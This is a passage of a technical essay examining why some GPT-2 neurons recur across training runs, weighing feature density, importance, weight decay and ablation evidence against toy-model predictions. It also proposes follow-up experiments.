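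These two explanations are hard to separate. A trained network with dropout switched off contains no random noise, so each neuron always gives the same activations for the same text. Any "error" in an "on" neuron must therefore be a response to something else in the text. The explanations differ in whether later layers use that response or just work despite it. Researchers could look at the tokens on which two duplicate neurons' activations differ. If one neuron were consistently more active for a recognisable group of tokens, and removing it made predictions on those tokens worse, it would probably carry a second feature.

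Some neurons that appear to be duplicates may respond to different variants of the same word. One neuron might specialise in the word "on" and another in "on" as a word-piece. Each could then be dedicated to its own narrower feature, which would be consistent with one neuron per feature. But Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons for the same word that responded to its variants in the same way, so this can't explain all the duplicates.

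### Whether weight decay favours duplicates

Weight decay penalises the squared length of a neuron's weights, which seems to favour two small neurons over one large one. If a neuron's input and output weights each have length 2, its penalty is 2² + 2² = 8, ignoring the bias. Doubling its output weights would double its effect and raise the penalty to 4 + 16 = 20. Adding an identical neuron would also double the effect, but would raise the total penalty to only 16.

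This comparison assumes that the large neuron's input weights stay the same. With a ReLU, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number does not change its effect. The effect depends on P, the product of the lengths of the input and output weight vectors. For a given P, the penalty is lowest, at 2P, when both lengths equal √P. The doubled neuron has P = 8, so its lowest penalty is 16, the same as for two neurons.

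If n identical neurons share a feature equally, each needs a product of P/n and has a minimum penalty of 2P/n, so the total is still 2P for any n. Weight decay therefore favors neither splitting a feature over several neurons nor merging exact copies.

Merging neurons that respond identically but have output weights in different directions does reduce the penalty. Two neurons with P = 4 each have a combined penalty of at least 16. A single neuron whose output weights are the sum of theirs could replace them. If their output weights are at right angles, the new neuron would have P = √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, and a penalty of about 11.3.

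GPT-2 uses GELU instead of ReLU, so rescaling its neurons slightly changes their effect. Suppose one neuron is replaced by two, each with its input and output weights divided by √2. When the single neuron's pre-activation would be −3, the pair's combined output is about −0.05 instead of −0.004. The pair switches off less fully, which is a small disadvantage if the feature needs a sharp response. Weight decay is therefore a poor explanation for duplicates in GPT-2, unless training fails to balance the input and output weights.

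### The beginning-of-sequence neurons

The 105 neurons that respond to the beginning-of-sequence token are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that each feature has one neuron. Each has the same activation on this token in every passage, so their outputs add up to the same vector. One neuron with the right output weights could produce that vector alone. There is no varying error for the other neurons to average out, and weight decay would favour a single neuron unless all 105 had parallel output weights.

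They are also unlikely to all be leftovers, since most of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues singled out for their large weights respond to this token. Weight decay shrinks weights that don't help the model, so large weights late in training suggest that a neuron is still useful.

These neurons may also carry other features. The beginning-of-sequence token always has its own position, so it never coincides with a word, a topic or any other property of the text. A neuron can therefore respond to both this token and an unrelated feature without interference between the two.

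The correlations exclude the beginning-of-sequence token, so any of the 105 neurons that count as universal must also respond to ordinary tokens in a similar way across runs. Unless that response is closely related to the start of a passage, the neuron is universal even though it carries at least two features.

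## Whether universal neurons carry dense features

In the toy models, a feature is more likely to get its own neuron if it is dense as well as important. Universal neurons should therefore carry features that occur more often than average. Nobody has measured the density of GPT-2's features directly, but Gurnee and colleagues measured how often its neurons activate and found that universal neurons activate unusually rarely.

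### How often universal neurons activate

Gurnee and colleagues computed each neuron's activation frequency, the fraction of tokens on which its activation is above zero, in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M. They then ranked each neuron against the others in its layer. GELU's output is positive exactly when the pre-activation is positive, so a neuron whose pre-activation is usually negative has a low activation frequency. Universal neurons typically had a large negative input bias, a large negative mean pre-activation and, as a result, a low activation frequency.

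The negative bias alone is weak evidence of how dense a neuron's feature is. Suppose the word "on" raises a neuron's pre-activation by 4, while the rest of the residual stream adds noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With no bias, the neuron activates on half of all tokens other than "on". With a bias of −2, it activates on only 2.3% of them but still on 97.7% of "on" tokens. The same bias would also filter out noise for a neuron with a much denser feature.

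The low activation frequency is more informative, because a neuron that cleanly detects one feature can't activate much less often than the feature occurs. The frequency therefore puts a rough upper limit on the feature's density. In this example, the neuron with the negative bias activates on about 3% of tokens if the feature is present on 1%, and on about 31% if the feature is present on 30%. So most universal neurons probably don't carry features that are present on a large share of tokens.

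### The neurons that activate most often

Gurnee and colleagues found a strong relation between how often a neuron activates and the cosine similarity of its input and output weights. Almost all neurons that activated very frequently had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. These neurons were mostly in the first quarter of the network and had a small excess correlation, so they were not universal. The cosine similarities of all neurons stayed roughly between −0.8 and 0.8. The pattern appeared in all three models, and Gurnee and colleagues list it among the results they do not fully understand.

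A neuron with opposite input and output weights reduces the signal that activates it. If the lengths of its two weight vectors multiply to 0.5 and their cosine similarity is −0.8, an activation of 5 lowers the signal along its input direction by 5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2, ignoring normalisation. If the neuron is active on nearly every token, it almost always shrinks the residual stream along that direction.

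Such neurons may not recur across runs because they are nearly linear, although no one appears to have tested this explanation. A neuron whose pre-activation has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 is active on 99.9% of tokens, and GELU passes most values in that range almost unchanged. Rotating a group of such neurons, and their output weights to match, would therefore barely change what the layer computes, so two runs could shrink the same directions with quite different neurons. If this is right, a linear map should predict the activations of one run's most active neurons from those of another run, even though the neurons don't match one by one.

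The argument also suggests that a very dense feature may not need a neuron. Later layers can read a signal directly from the residual stream if they only need a linear function of it. The toy networks have no such bypass, because every feature must pass through the hidden layer.

The very active neurons may also make universal neurons look less active than they are. Unigram neurons are mostly in the first two layers, which contain many of the model's most active neurons. A unigram neuron could therefore rank low in its layer but have fairly ordinary activity for the network as a whole.

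### Activation frequency and feature density

A neuron can activate often because it carries one dense feature or because it carries many sparse ones. If it activates whenever at least one of n independent features is present, and each has density p, its activation frequency is

f = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the neuron carries 20 features, each present on 1% of tokens, it activates on about 18% of tokens. The table shows how dense the features would be if a neuron that activates this often carried fewer or more of them.

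| Features carried by a neuron that activates on 18% of tokens | Density of each feature |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 5 | 3.9% |
| 20 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

A universal neuron that carries one feature and activates on 3% of tokens would be active much less often than this neuron. But if this neuron carried seven or more features, the universal neuron's feature would be denser than any of them.

The formula assumes that one feature is enough to activate the neuron. This is doubtful for most non-universal neurons, because their pre-activations are close to a bell curve, as if many weak influences were added together. How often such a neuron activates depends only on how many standard deviations its mean pre-activation lies below zero. If the mean is one standard deviation below, the neuron activates on 16% of tokens, and if it is two below, on 2.3%. Training can change that distance by changing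 the bias, without any feature becoming more or less common.

A neuron can also have a high activation frequency when the only feature it carries is rare. For example, if "on" makes up 1% of the text, a neuron that signals "on" by being inactive on that token and active on all others has a frequency of 99%.

The low activation frequency of universal neurons therefore doesn't refute the toy models. They predict that features with their own neurons are denser than features that share neurons, and nobody has measured the density of the shared features in GPT-2. Unigram neurons would allow a partial test, because tokens are easy to count. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the average token makes up about 0.002% of a text. If "on" makes up 0.5%, its neuron is inactive on almost every token, but the feature is still about 250 times as dense as the average token. If density affects which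 features get their own neurons, the tokens with universal neurons should be much more common than the rest of the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues' examples include neurons for "on" and "an", but a few examples aren't enough to establish this pattern.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* provides some indirect evidence that common features come first. For Pythia models of several sizes, it took the neurons with counterparts in OPT models and sorted the 20 contexts that most activated each one into five kinds of text. Relative to their share of the data, code and mathematics made up more of these contexts as model size increased, while general prose and conversation made up less. Neurons without counterparts showed no such shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of data, so the larger ones had not seen more code.

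One would expect this shift if widespread features get recurring neurons first and larger models have room for more specialised ones. But the study didn't measure how dense individual features are, and its theoretical model treats frequency as only one part of a feature's importance, along with how predictive and task-relevant the feature is. The shift therefore can't show that density is the cause.

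### Whether excess correlation disfavours dense features

A dense feature might also have a dedicated neuron in every run and still fail the test for universality. Excess correlation is a neuron's best-match correlation, which can't exceed 1, minus its random baseline. A neuron with a baseline above 0.5 therefore can't count as universal, even if it has a perfect counterpart in every run.

The baseline is high when a signal affects a whole layer, because random mixtures of the layer's neurons then follow the signal too. This could easily happen in GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, all 3,072 neurons in a layer receive the same residual stream of 768 numbers, so a strong signal there can reach many of them.

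An idealised case shows how density enters. Suppose two runs each have a neuron that follows a feature perfectly. The feature also shifts the activation of every other neuron in the layer, up or down, by half of that neuron's usual standard deviation. Apart from this, the neurons are independent and equally variable. If the feature accounts for a share c² of each neuron's variance, the best of 3,072 random mixtures has a correlation with it of about

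b = 3.5c / √(1 + 11.25c²)

where 3.5 is roughly how many standard deviations the largest of 3,072 random draws lies above the mean. A denser feature shifts the other neurons more often, so it accounts for more of their variance.

| Density of the feature | Share of each neuron's variance | Best match | Baseline | Excess correlation | Universal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | Yes |
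| 10% | 2.2% | 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | Yes |
| 30% | 5.0% | 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | No |

The neurons match perfectly in all three rows, but the densest feature fails. A feature that accounts for only about 2.6% of the variance of every neuron in the layer is enough to disqualify a perfect match.

The effect depends on the signal being very widespread. If the feature with a density of 30% affected only a tenth of the neurons, its baseline would be about 0.24 and its neuron would easily qualify as universal. Measurements would be needed to tell whether GPT-2 has signals that affect whole layers this strongly.

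The published data don't settle this question. Gurnee and colleagues show how the best matches, baselines and excess correlations are distributed over all the neurons in each model, but they don't separate neurons by activation frequency. A very active neuron with a small excess correlation might have a good counterpart that the measure misses (for example, a best match of 0.9 and a baseline of 0.6) or no good counterpart at all (a best match of 0.4 and a baseline of 0.3). Plotting both numbers against activation frequency would distinguish these cases without training any new models. The later work on checkpoints by Nandan and colleagues isn't an independent check, because it uses the same kind of baseline and the same threshold of 0.5.

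Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, raise a similar concern that the baseline might grow faster with model size than the best match among real neurons does. This could make larger models seem to have fewer universal neurons. They suggest a baseline that stays fixed across sizes, but they have not tested it on neurons.

Their concern comes from a different measure, centered kernel alignment, which compares the overall geometry of two models' representations. In the LLaMA-1 family, correcting this measure for chance turned an upward trend with model size into a downward one. The family has too few models for the reversal to be statistically convincing, but it shows that subtracting a chance maximum can change the direction of a result.

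A search for mutual nearest neighbours, such as the one in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, subtracts no baseline and so avoids this bias. But the paper measures the selectivity of language-model neurons by their output weights, not by how often they activate.

### Position and context neurons

Some universal neurons seem to carry dense features. A position neuron responds to a feature that every token has, though how often it activates depends on its pattern. In passages of 512 tokens, a neuron active throughout the first half activates on 50% of tokens, while one active only for the first ten activates on 2%. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons with various positional patterns, so some of them probably activate often. These neurons also show that a signal can be available throughout the residual stream, as position is in GPT-2's first layer, without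 raising the baseline so much that the neurons responding to it fail to qualify as universal.

Context neurons carry features that are present on nearly every token within certain passages, but the overall density of these features depends on how common the passages are. The universal neuron for medical text can stay active over a whole abstract, and others are always active in text that isn't English. If 5% of the text were medical, the medical feature would be ten times as dense as a word that makes up 0.5% of tokens. Its neuron could still have a low activation frequency, because the feature would be absent from the other 95% of the text.

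Researchers had noticed neurons like these before anyone compared GPT-2's neurons across seeds. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that predict whether a feature is present using only k neurons. High accuracy with k = 1 means that one neuron nearly suffices to detect the feature. They concluded that early layers represent many features with combinations of neurons in superposition, while middle layers have "seemingly dedicated neurons" for higher-level features of the context.

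The word "seemingly" matters because a neuron that accurately detects one feature may also respond to others. The probes were also run on each model separately, so the results can't show that the same neurons would reappear in a model trained with a new seed. They do support the idea that features lasting over long stretches of text are good candidates for dedicated neurons.

The finding about early layers can be reconciled with the universal unigram neurons in GPT-2's first two layers if those layers have dedicated neurons for a few common words and use combinations of neurons for everything else. That division would fit the density prediction well, but neither study tested whether the words with dedicated neurons are the common ones.

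### Dense features in sparse autoencoders

More recent research on dense features mostly uses sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction, together with its activation, is called a latent. Latents are meant to correspond to single features, so a latent's activation frequency is usually a better guide to a feature's density than a neuron's.

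Some sparse autoencoder latents activate on 10 to 50% of tokens, and researchers had suspected these were errors of the method. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Google's open language model Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions used by the dense latents from one layer's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions used by an equal number of sparser latents, dense latents appeared again. The density therefore comes from the model, not the autoencoder's training.

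The dense latents resemble some of the universal neuron families. Some latents track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or passage. Others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter, or distinguish nouns, verbs and other content words from words such as "the". But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

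Their findings suggest why a dense feature might be hard to find by matching neurons. Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, one for each end of the same line. A GELU neuron passes on only the positive side of its input, so representing the whole line would take two neurons, as in the toy network that computes absolute values. Each neuron might still have a counterpart in another model, but no single neuron would represent the whole feature.

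Other dense latents seem to change their meaning with the context. One pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such directions, and a language model judged which side of the pair the resulting text favoured. It found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when it had examples from the same passage, but 53 to 80% when the examples came from other passages. If two runs assigned topics to the sides of a pair differently, their activations would correlate poorly even if both runs used the same mechanism.

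These experiments don't compare models trained from different seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested recurrence more directly in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by training 96 autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of a single GPT-2 model. They counted a latent as recurring in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Latents that recurred in at least 95% of the other autoencoders activated on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for latents that recurred in at most 5%.

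The recurring latents were thus about 2.4 times as frequent as the unstable ones, which is the direction the density prediction requires. Universal neurons show the opposite pattern, perhaps because a neuron's frequency is more likely than a latent's to combine the frequencies of many different features. But only the autoencoder's seed changed, so the result shows which features an autoencoder reliably finds in one model, not which ones GPT-2 reliably learns. An autoencoder may find frequent features more easily just because it sees more examples of them. Both groups' average frequencies are also far below the 10% that Sun and colleagues use to define a dense latent.

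The latents that did not recur individually still occupied a similar subspace in each autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that autoencoders trained from different seeds often divide the same region of the activations along different axes. In their experiment this happened to the less frequent latents, whereas the argument about nearly linear neurons predicts it for the most active neurons. The finding and the prediction could both be right, because an autoencoder's latents and a model's neurons become special directions for different reasons.

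*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes the more relevant comparison, between separately trained copies of Pythia-70m. It reports that their features lie in different directions in the residual stream but match after a suitable rotation. This is a weaker result than finding the same neurons in each copy, because a rotation can align features that no single neuron carries.

No published study seems to have tested whether dense features recur across model seeds. Such a test could use PolyPythias, a public collection that Shi and colleagues point to, which has ten training runs for each model size. Researchers could train autoencoders on several of these runs, match the latents by their activations on the same text, and compare how often dense and sparse latents recur. They could then repeat the search with neurons to see whether the dense features that recur have dedicated neurons.

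## Whether universal neurons carry important features

The importance account predicts that universal neurons should carry important features as well as dense ones. The evidence from GPT-2 is that universal neurons have unusually large weights and that removing them damages the model's predictions. Neither finding quite measures importance as defined in the toy models.

### Three meanings of importance

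In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, importance is the weight Iᵢ that researchers put on errors for feature i. It is a property of features, not neurons, and it doesn't depend on how often a feature occurs.

GPT-2's training loss doesn't include a number for each feature's importance, so researchers use measurements of neurons as substitutes. One is the weight decay penalty on a neuron's weights. The other is how much the loss rises when researchers remove the neuron from the trained model.

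Ranking features by how much the loss rises when they are removed can give a different order from ranking them by importance, Iᵢ. Suppose that "on" has an importance of 20 and is present 1% of the time, while "comma" has an importance of 1 and is present half the time. If each has its own dimension in a toy network with no bias, setting that dimension to zero raises the loss by Iᵢp/3, where p is the feature's density. The loss rises by 0.067 for "on" and 0.167 for "comma", so removal ranks "comma" higher even though its importance is a twentieth of that of "on".

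This difference is not necessarily a drawback, because removal measures approximately importance multiplied by density, and that product roughly determines whether a feature gets its own dimension. The more serious problem is that both substitutes score only neurons, so a feature spread over hundreds of neurons has no score to compare.

### What large weights imply

Gurnee and colleagues computed ‖w_in‖² + ‖w_out‖², the sum of the squared lengths of a neuron's input and output weights, for every neuron in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M. Universal neurons typically ranked high within their layer. Gurnee and colleagues take this to imply that universal neurons are important, because weight decay penalizes large weights.

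Suppose training minimises L + (λ/2)‖w‖², where L is the prediction loss, w contains one neuron's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At a minimum, the gradient of L with respect to w equals −λw. Scaling up all the neuron's weights by 1% would therefore lower L by about 0.01λ‖w‖². The squared length ‖w‖² thus measures how much the predictions would gain from a slightly stronger neuron, not how much they would lose without it.

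A neuron whose removal does more harm can have a smaller squared length if its benefit levels off as it gets stronger. Suppose the benefit is 1 − e^(−ks), where s is the neuron's strength relative to its trained strength and k determines how quickly the benefit levels off. If k = 1, removing the neuron reduces the benefit by 0.63, and the benefit is still growing at a rate of 0.37 when s = 1. If k = 5, removal reduces the benefit by 0.99, but the rate is only 0.03, so the neuron would have less than a tenth of the squared length.

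The derivation is only approximate for GPT-2, because training stops before reaching an exact minimum and common optimisers rescale the gradients. Gurnee and colleagues also applied standard preprocessing to the weights, which usually merges the normalisation scales into the input weights. If theirs did, the lengths they measured are not exactly the ones that weight decay penalised.

Large weights may also just reflect selectivity. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is −2 on most tokens but rises to 8 on the word "on". Normalisation gives all input vectors about the same length, so such a sharp response often requires large input weights. Universal neurons tend to have rare, strong triggers, which probably explains some of their extra weight, whether or not those triggers are useful.

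But selectivity also makes large weights harder to maintain. Weight decay shrinks a neuron's weights at every step, while the pressure to keep them large comes almost entirely from tokens that activate the neuron. A neuron active on 1% of tokens needs 20 times as much pressure per active token as one active on 20% to keep weights of the same length. Universal neurons have large weights and activate rarely, which suggests that they are useful when they do activate. This kind of usefulness is closer to Iᵢ than to the effect of removing the neuron.

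This evidence is weak because a neuron can evidently have very large weights without carrying an important feature of the text. Most of the neurons with the largest weights respond to the beginning-of-sequence token, and Gurnee and colleagues found them "relatively uninteresting", though they may still help to switch off attention heads.

The beginning-of-sequence neurons alone can't explain why universal neurons typically have large weights. Even if all 105 that Gurnee and colleagues observed were among GPT-2 medium's 1,253 universal neurons, they would make up only 8% of the total.

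### Removing the universal neurons

Nandan and colleagues tested importance more directly by setting the outputs of all universal neurons to zero at each of their three checkpoints of GPT-2 small. They did the same with a control group of non-universal neurons and compared the effects on the model's predictions.

They measured the change in the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and altered predictions:

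KL(P‖Q) = (1/|T|) Σₜ Σₓ Pₜ(x) log [Pₜ(x) / Qₜ(x)]

Here T is the set of positions in the text, x runs over the vocabulary, and Pₜ and Qₜ are the model's probabilities at position t before and after the removal.

For example, suppose only two tokens can come next, and removing some neurons changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%. The KL divergence is 0.23 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The loss rises by 0.41 if the likelier token comes next and falls by 1.39 if the other one does. If the original probabilities were accurate, the average rise in the loss would also be 0.23. KL divergence is positive whenever the predictions change, so the loss is needed to tell whether they got worse.

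Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially and raised the loss at all three checkpoints, while removing the control group had little effect. The pattern was the same when Nandan and colleagues defined universal neurons with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. They conclude that universal neurons are "core components of the model's learned algorithm".

They also removed neurons one layer at a time. Removing the universal neurons of the first layer had a far larger effect than removing those of any deeper layer. They interpret this as a sign that the first-layer neurons encode especially critical information, but removing any first-layer neuron can affect every later layer. To show that the universal ones are special, the control group would have to be an equal number of other first-layer neurons.

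### An implausible control

According to the results section of the July 2025 version, removing "all non-universal neurons" produces minimal change. At 300,000 steps, that would be about 34,760 neurons, or 94% of those in GPT-2 small. Each has 768 input weights, 768 output weights and a bias, so together they account for about 53 million of the model's 124 million parameters. If the model worked almost as well without them, that would be more remarkable than any finding about universal neurons.

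Universal neurons are very unlikely to carry all the important features. Nearly all the neurons that are active on almost every token are non-universal, and most of these are in the first quarter of the network. Removing them would change the input to later layers at almost every position in the text.

The control group may have been a smaller sample. The methods section calls it just "control (non-universal) neurons", and the paper never gives its size. But the appendix on individual layers again describes removing all the universal or all the non-universal neurons in a layer. An error in the code is another possibility.

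The size of the group matters because removing more neurons should do more damage. The table compares the expected effects of removing about 2,100 universal neurons and removing the control group, assuming that every neuron is equally important and that the effects add up.

| Control group | Neurons in control group | Effect of universal neurons relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| All non-universal neurons | 34,760 | 0.06 times |
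| Sample of equal size | 2,100 | 1 time |
| Small sample | 200 | 10.5 times |

If the universal neurons had a larger effect than an equal number of control neurons, that would be good evidence that they matter more than other neurons, provided that the two groups had similar numbers in each layer. Even a tenfold larger effect than a sample of 200 control neurons would not be evidence of this. A larger effect than the full control group would be very surprising.

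As long as the size is unknown, the experiment can't show whether a universal neuron is more important than a typical one, or by how much. It does show that GPT-2 small depends on its universal neurons as a group, but the same might be true of any 2,100 neurons that included many from the first layer.

The comparison would be easy to repeat because the models are public. Researchers could draw several hundred random groups of non-universal neurons, each with as many neurons in every layer as the universal group, and check how many of these groups do as much damage.

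### What zero removes

Setting a neuron to zero removes its average contribution to later layers as well as the information it carries. If its activation is usually about 3, those layers have adapted to that constant contribution and lose it on every input.

If later layers use the activation linearly and errors are squared, replacing an activation of mean μ and variance σ² with a constant c produces an average error of σ² + (μ − c)². The first term comes from losing the neuron's information, and the second from using a constant that differs from the mean. The table compares two neurons whose pre-activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

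| Mean pre-activation | Mean activation after GELU | Error from the wrong constant if c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.98 | 8.9 |
| −2 | −0.05 | 0.003 |

For the neuron with the positive mean, using the wrong constant causes about nine times as much error as losing information does. The other neuron is more like a typical universal neuron, and its normal value is close to zero.

A better method would choose the replacement more carefully. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares methods that remove all of a component's dependence on the input. If one such method damages the model more than another, the extra damage can't be due entirely to removing the component, because the other method removes it too. Li and Janson therefore argue that researchers should measure importance with the method that does the least damage.

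By this standard, zeroing overstates the importance of very active neurons, most of which are not universal. If Nandan and colleagues' control group was as large as the universal group and similarly spread over the layers, zeroing biased the comparison against the universal neurons, which makes their larger effect more impressive.

The beginning-of-sequence neurons could bias the result in the other direction. Gurnee and colleagues excluded the beginning-of-sequence token from their correlations, but Nandan and colleagues don't say whether they did. If a neuron had an activation of 20 on this token, once every 512 tokens, and otherwise varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, the token would account for 76% of its variance. Two such neurons in different runs would have a correlation of about 0.76 even if they had nothing else in common, and they would count as universal if the baseline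 were low enough.

If the sample included beginning-of-sequence neurons, zeroing them would remove a large signal from the start of every passage and could disturb many attention heads. The loss would rise sharply even though these neurons carry no feature of the text. Repeating the experiment without them would show how much of the rise they cause.

Zeroing a neuron also removes information from tokens on which it seems to be inactive. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) examined neurons with strongly non-Gaussian pre-activations in two language models. The non-Gaussian structure was among the positive values in OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, but mostly among the negative values in Pythia-1.4B, which uses GELU. GELU's output for negative values is small but not always zero. One of the Pythia neurons gave quite different outputs for fairly similar inputs.

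Since universal neurons have negative pre-activations on most tokens, some of the damage from zeroing them could come from signals unrelated to their labels. For a neuron labeled "on", researchers could compare the rise in loss at the word "on" with the rise everywhere else. If most of the rise came from elsewhere, the neuron would be important, but not mainly because it carries "on".

### Duplicates and alternative routes

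Removing neurons one at a time can make an important feature look unimportant. Suppose five neurons respond to "on" and later layers need the combined signal of any three. Removing any one of them doesn't hurt the model's performance, so each gets an importance of zero, but removing all five eliminates the whole benefit the model got from them.

Qin and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, identified a small set of neurons in language models with around 70 billion parameters. Disabling the whole set reduced the models' scores to zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, but disabling only part of it had little effect. Dividing the total effect by the number of neurons would therefore give a misleading value for each one.

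Nandan and colleagues removed all the universal neurons at once, so universal duplicates could not compensate for one another. However, this may make the comparison with a random control group unfair. If a feature is spread over 20 non-universal neurons, removing 2,100 neurons at random would remove only about one of them, whereas a feature with five universal neurons would lose all five when the universal group is removed. Removing the universal group could therefore do more damage even if both features were equally important.

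A fairer control would group non-universal neurons by similarity, for example by the correlation of their activations within one run, and remove whole groups. Removing universal neurons one family at a time would also help separate the importance of a feature from the number of neurons that carry it.

Removal experiments can also understate a feature's importance when other parts of the model carry the same information. Gurnee and colleagues note that previous-token neurons may duplicate what other parts of the model do, which makes these experiments harder to interpret. If an attention head also carries the information that the previous token contains a comma, removing the comma neuron may do little harm, even if the model needs that information. A small effect therefore shows only that the model can manage without the neuron, and the feature may still be important.

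### Important functions whose neurons keep changing

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) used the kind of control that the GPT-2 experiment lacks. It followed a larger model, OpenCoder-1.5B, through most of its training, from 4.19 billion tokens to 2.03 trillion, to find out which neurons respond to each of 169 elements of Python, such as the for loop, and whether these neurons stay the same.

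Wilam used matched prompts to measure each neuron's response to an element, as in *Calibrated concept profiles*. The 5% of neurons with the strongest response, 7,373 of 147,456, are the element's carriers. For 16 elements, the grammar strongly limits what can come next at certain positions. For example, a colon must follow "for x in y". At these positions, Wilam compared the loss after removing the current carriers with the loss after removing random groups of the same size.

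| Tokens seen in training | Extra loss from removing carriers, median (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 |

A difference of 0.40 nats means that removing the carriers leaves the correct token with about two-thirds of the probability it would have after removing a random group. The effect varied widely between elements. At the end of training, removing the carriers did more damage than removing any of 320 random groups for eight of the 16 elements. The median effect also depended on how Wilam standardised the activations, and another reasonable choice gave 0.73 nats instead of 0.40.

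After the first 4% of training, the model's loss at most of these positions stopped falling, but removing the carriers had an increasingly large effect because the model came to rely on them more. This is a problem for any study that uses removal to measure a feature's importance, because the result depends partly on how the model's computation is arranged, not only on how useful the feature is.

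The carriers never settled. Late in training, about 30% of an element's carriers changed over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, more than measurement noise would explain. Only 14% of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end of training. Removing the old group at that point raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing a random group, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.42, so the old group was no longer clearly more important than a random one. Tests with artificial data showed that Wilam's method would almost always have detected carriers that settled abruptly, or gradually before about 500 billion tokens, but not carriers that settled gradually later.

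More common elements did not keep a larger fraction of their carriers. The rank correlation between an element's frequency and the fraction it kept had a median of −0.07 early in training and −0.03 later. If frequent use tied a function to particular neurons, this correlation should have been clearly positive.

Of five possible explanations, Wilam found the most support for the view that many groups of neurons can perform the same function and that training moves between them. Of the neurons that stopped being carriers, 57% later became carriers of the same element again, compared with 17% of similar neurons outside the group. If training can move between equivalent arrangements within one run, two runs with different seeds could easily end up with different ones. That supports the different-axes explanation and counts against the idea that importance alone determines which neurons carry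 a function.

But this change within a single run doesn't measure recurrence across seeds. Wilam tracks neurons by their number in the network, whereas Gurnee and colleagues match them by their activations. If neuron 17 stopped responding to `for` loops and neuron 900 started responding to them in exactly the same way, the carriers would have changed, but a search from another run could find an equally good match before and after the switch. Conversely, each run could keep the same carriers throughout training and still have no neurons in common with other runs.

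The groups are also much larger than a dedicated neuron or a few duplicates. A few dedicated neurons for the for loop could remain among the 7,373 carriers while thousands of weaker ones entered and left the group. Wilam found the same continuing change in smaller groups, but even these had at least 744 neurons.

In GPT-2 small, over 80% of universal neurons were still universal 100,000 steps later. OpenCoder's carriers were less stable, with about 35% changing beyond the noise over 50,000 to 100,000 steps late in training. Universal neurons may be an unusually stable minority, but the models, training data and definitions differ too much for the comparison to show this. Wilam sees no conflict between the findings, because a neuron matched across seeds is a different object from a large group of carriers.

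### A score for each feature

The importance account is a claim about features, including those that have no neuron of their own, so measuring the importance of universal neurons can't show that the other features are less important. To test the account, researchers would need to score each feature's importance without using its neurons, then check whether the highest-scoring features are the ones with universal neurons.

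Researchers could start with single words, choosing 1,000 tokens of widely varying frequency without looking at any neurons. For a token such as "on", they could subtract the first feed-forward layer's average output for that token wherever it appears, and add the layer's average output over all tokens. This would remove what the layer usually contributes about the word, whether that comes from one neuron or many. The word's own token vector would remain, so the score would measure only what the layer adds to it.

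The average rise in loss per occurrence of a word would roughly correspond to Iᵢ, and multiplying it by the word's frequency would give the word's total importance. If the importance account is right, this total should predict which words have universal neurons. It could also do so if chance decides, but only if more important words are also easier to learn. Repeating the measurement in all five runs would also test the assumption that the same features are important in models trained on the same text.

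Other methods could extend the test to features that are harder to define. Wilam cites Bayazit and colleagues, who used crosscoders, which are networks that learn a common set of features for several versions of a model. They reported that the features' causal importance consolidates during training. Researchers could compare scores for causal importance with a list of universal neurons.

A small version of the test could use existing results. Gurnee and colleagues found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. If all 26 were scored for importance, each of those 18 could be compared with each of the other 8, giving 144 pairs. The letter with the neuron should score higher in most pairs if the importance account is right, and in about half if importance makes no difference.

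## Whether universal neurons are gating neurons

A neuron can matter to a model because of what it controls, even if it carries no important feature of the text. If every training run needs something to control the same component, that might explain why the neuron recurs across runs. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 that seem to work this way, but they didn't show that these neurons are among the universal ones.

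### What counts as gating

Whether a neuron is a gate depends on what its output does, not on what activates it, so the same neuron can detect a feature and act as a gate. The families of universal neurons, such as unigram and position neurons, are defined only by what activates them, so a neuron in one of these families may also be a gate.

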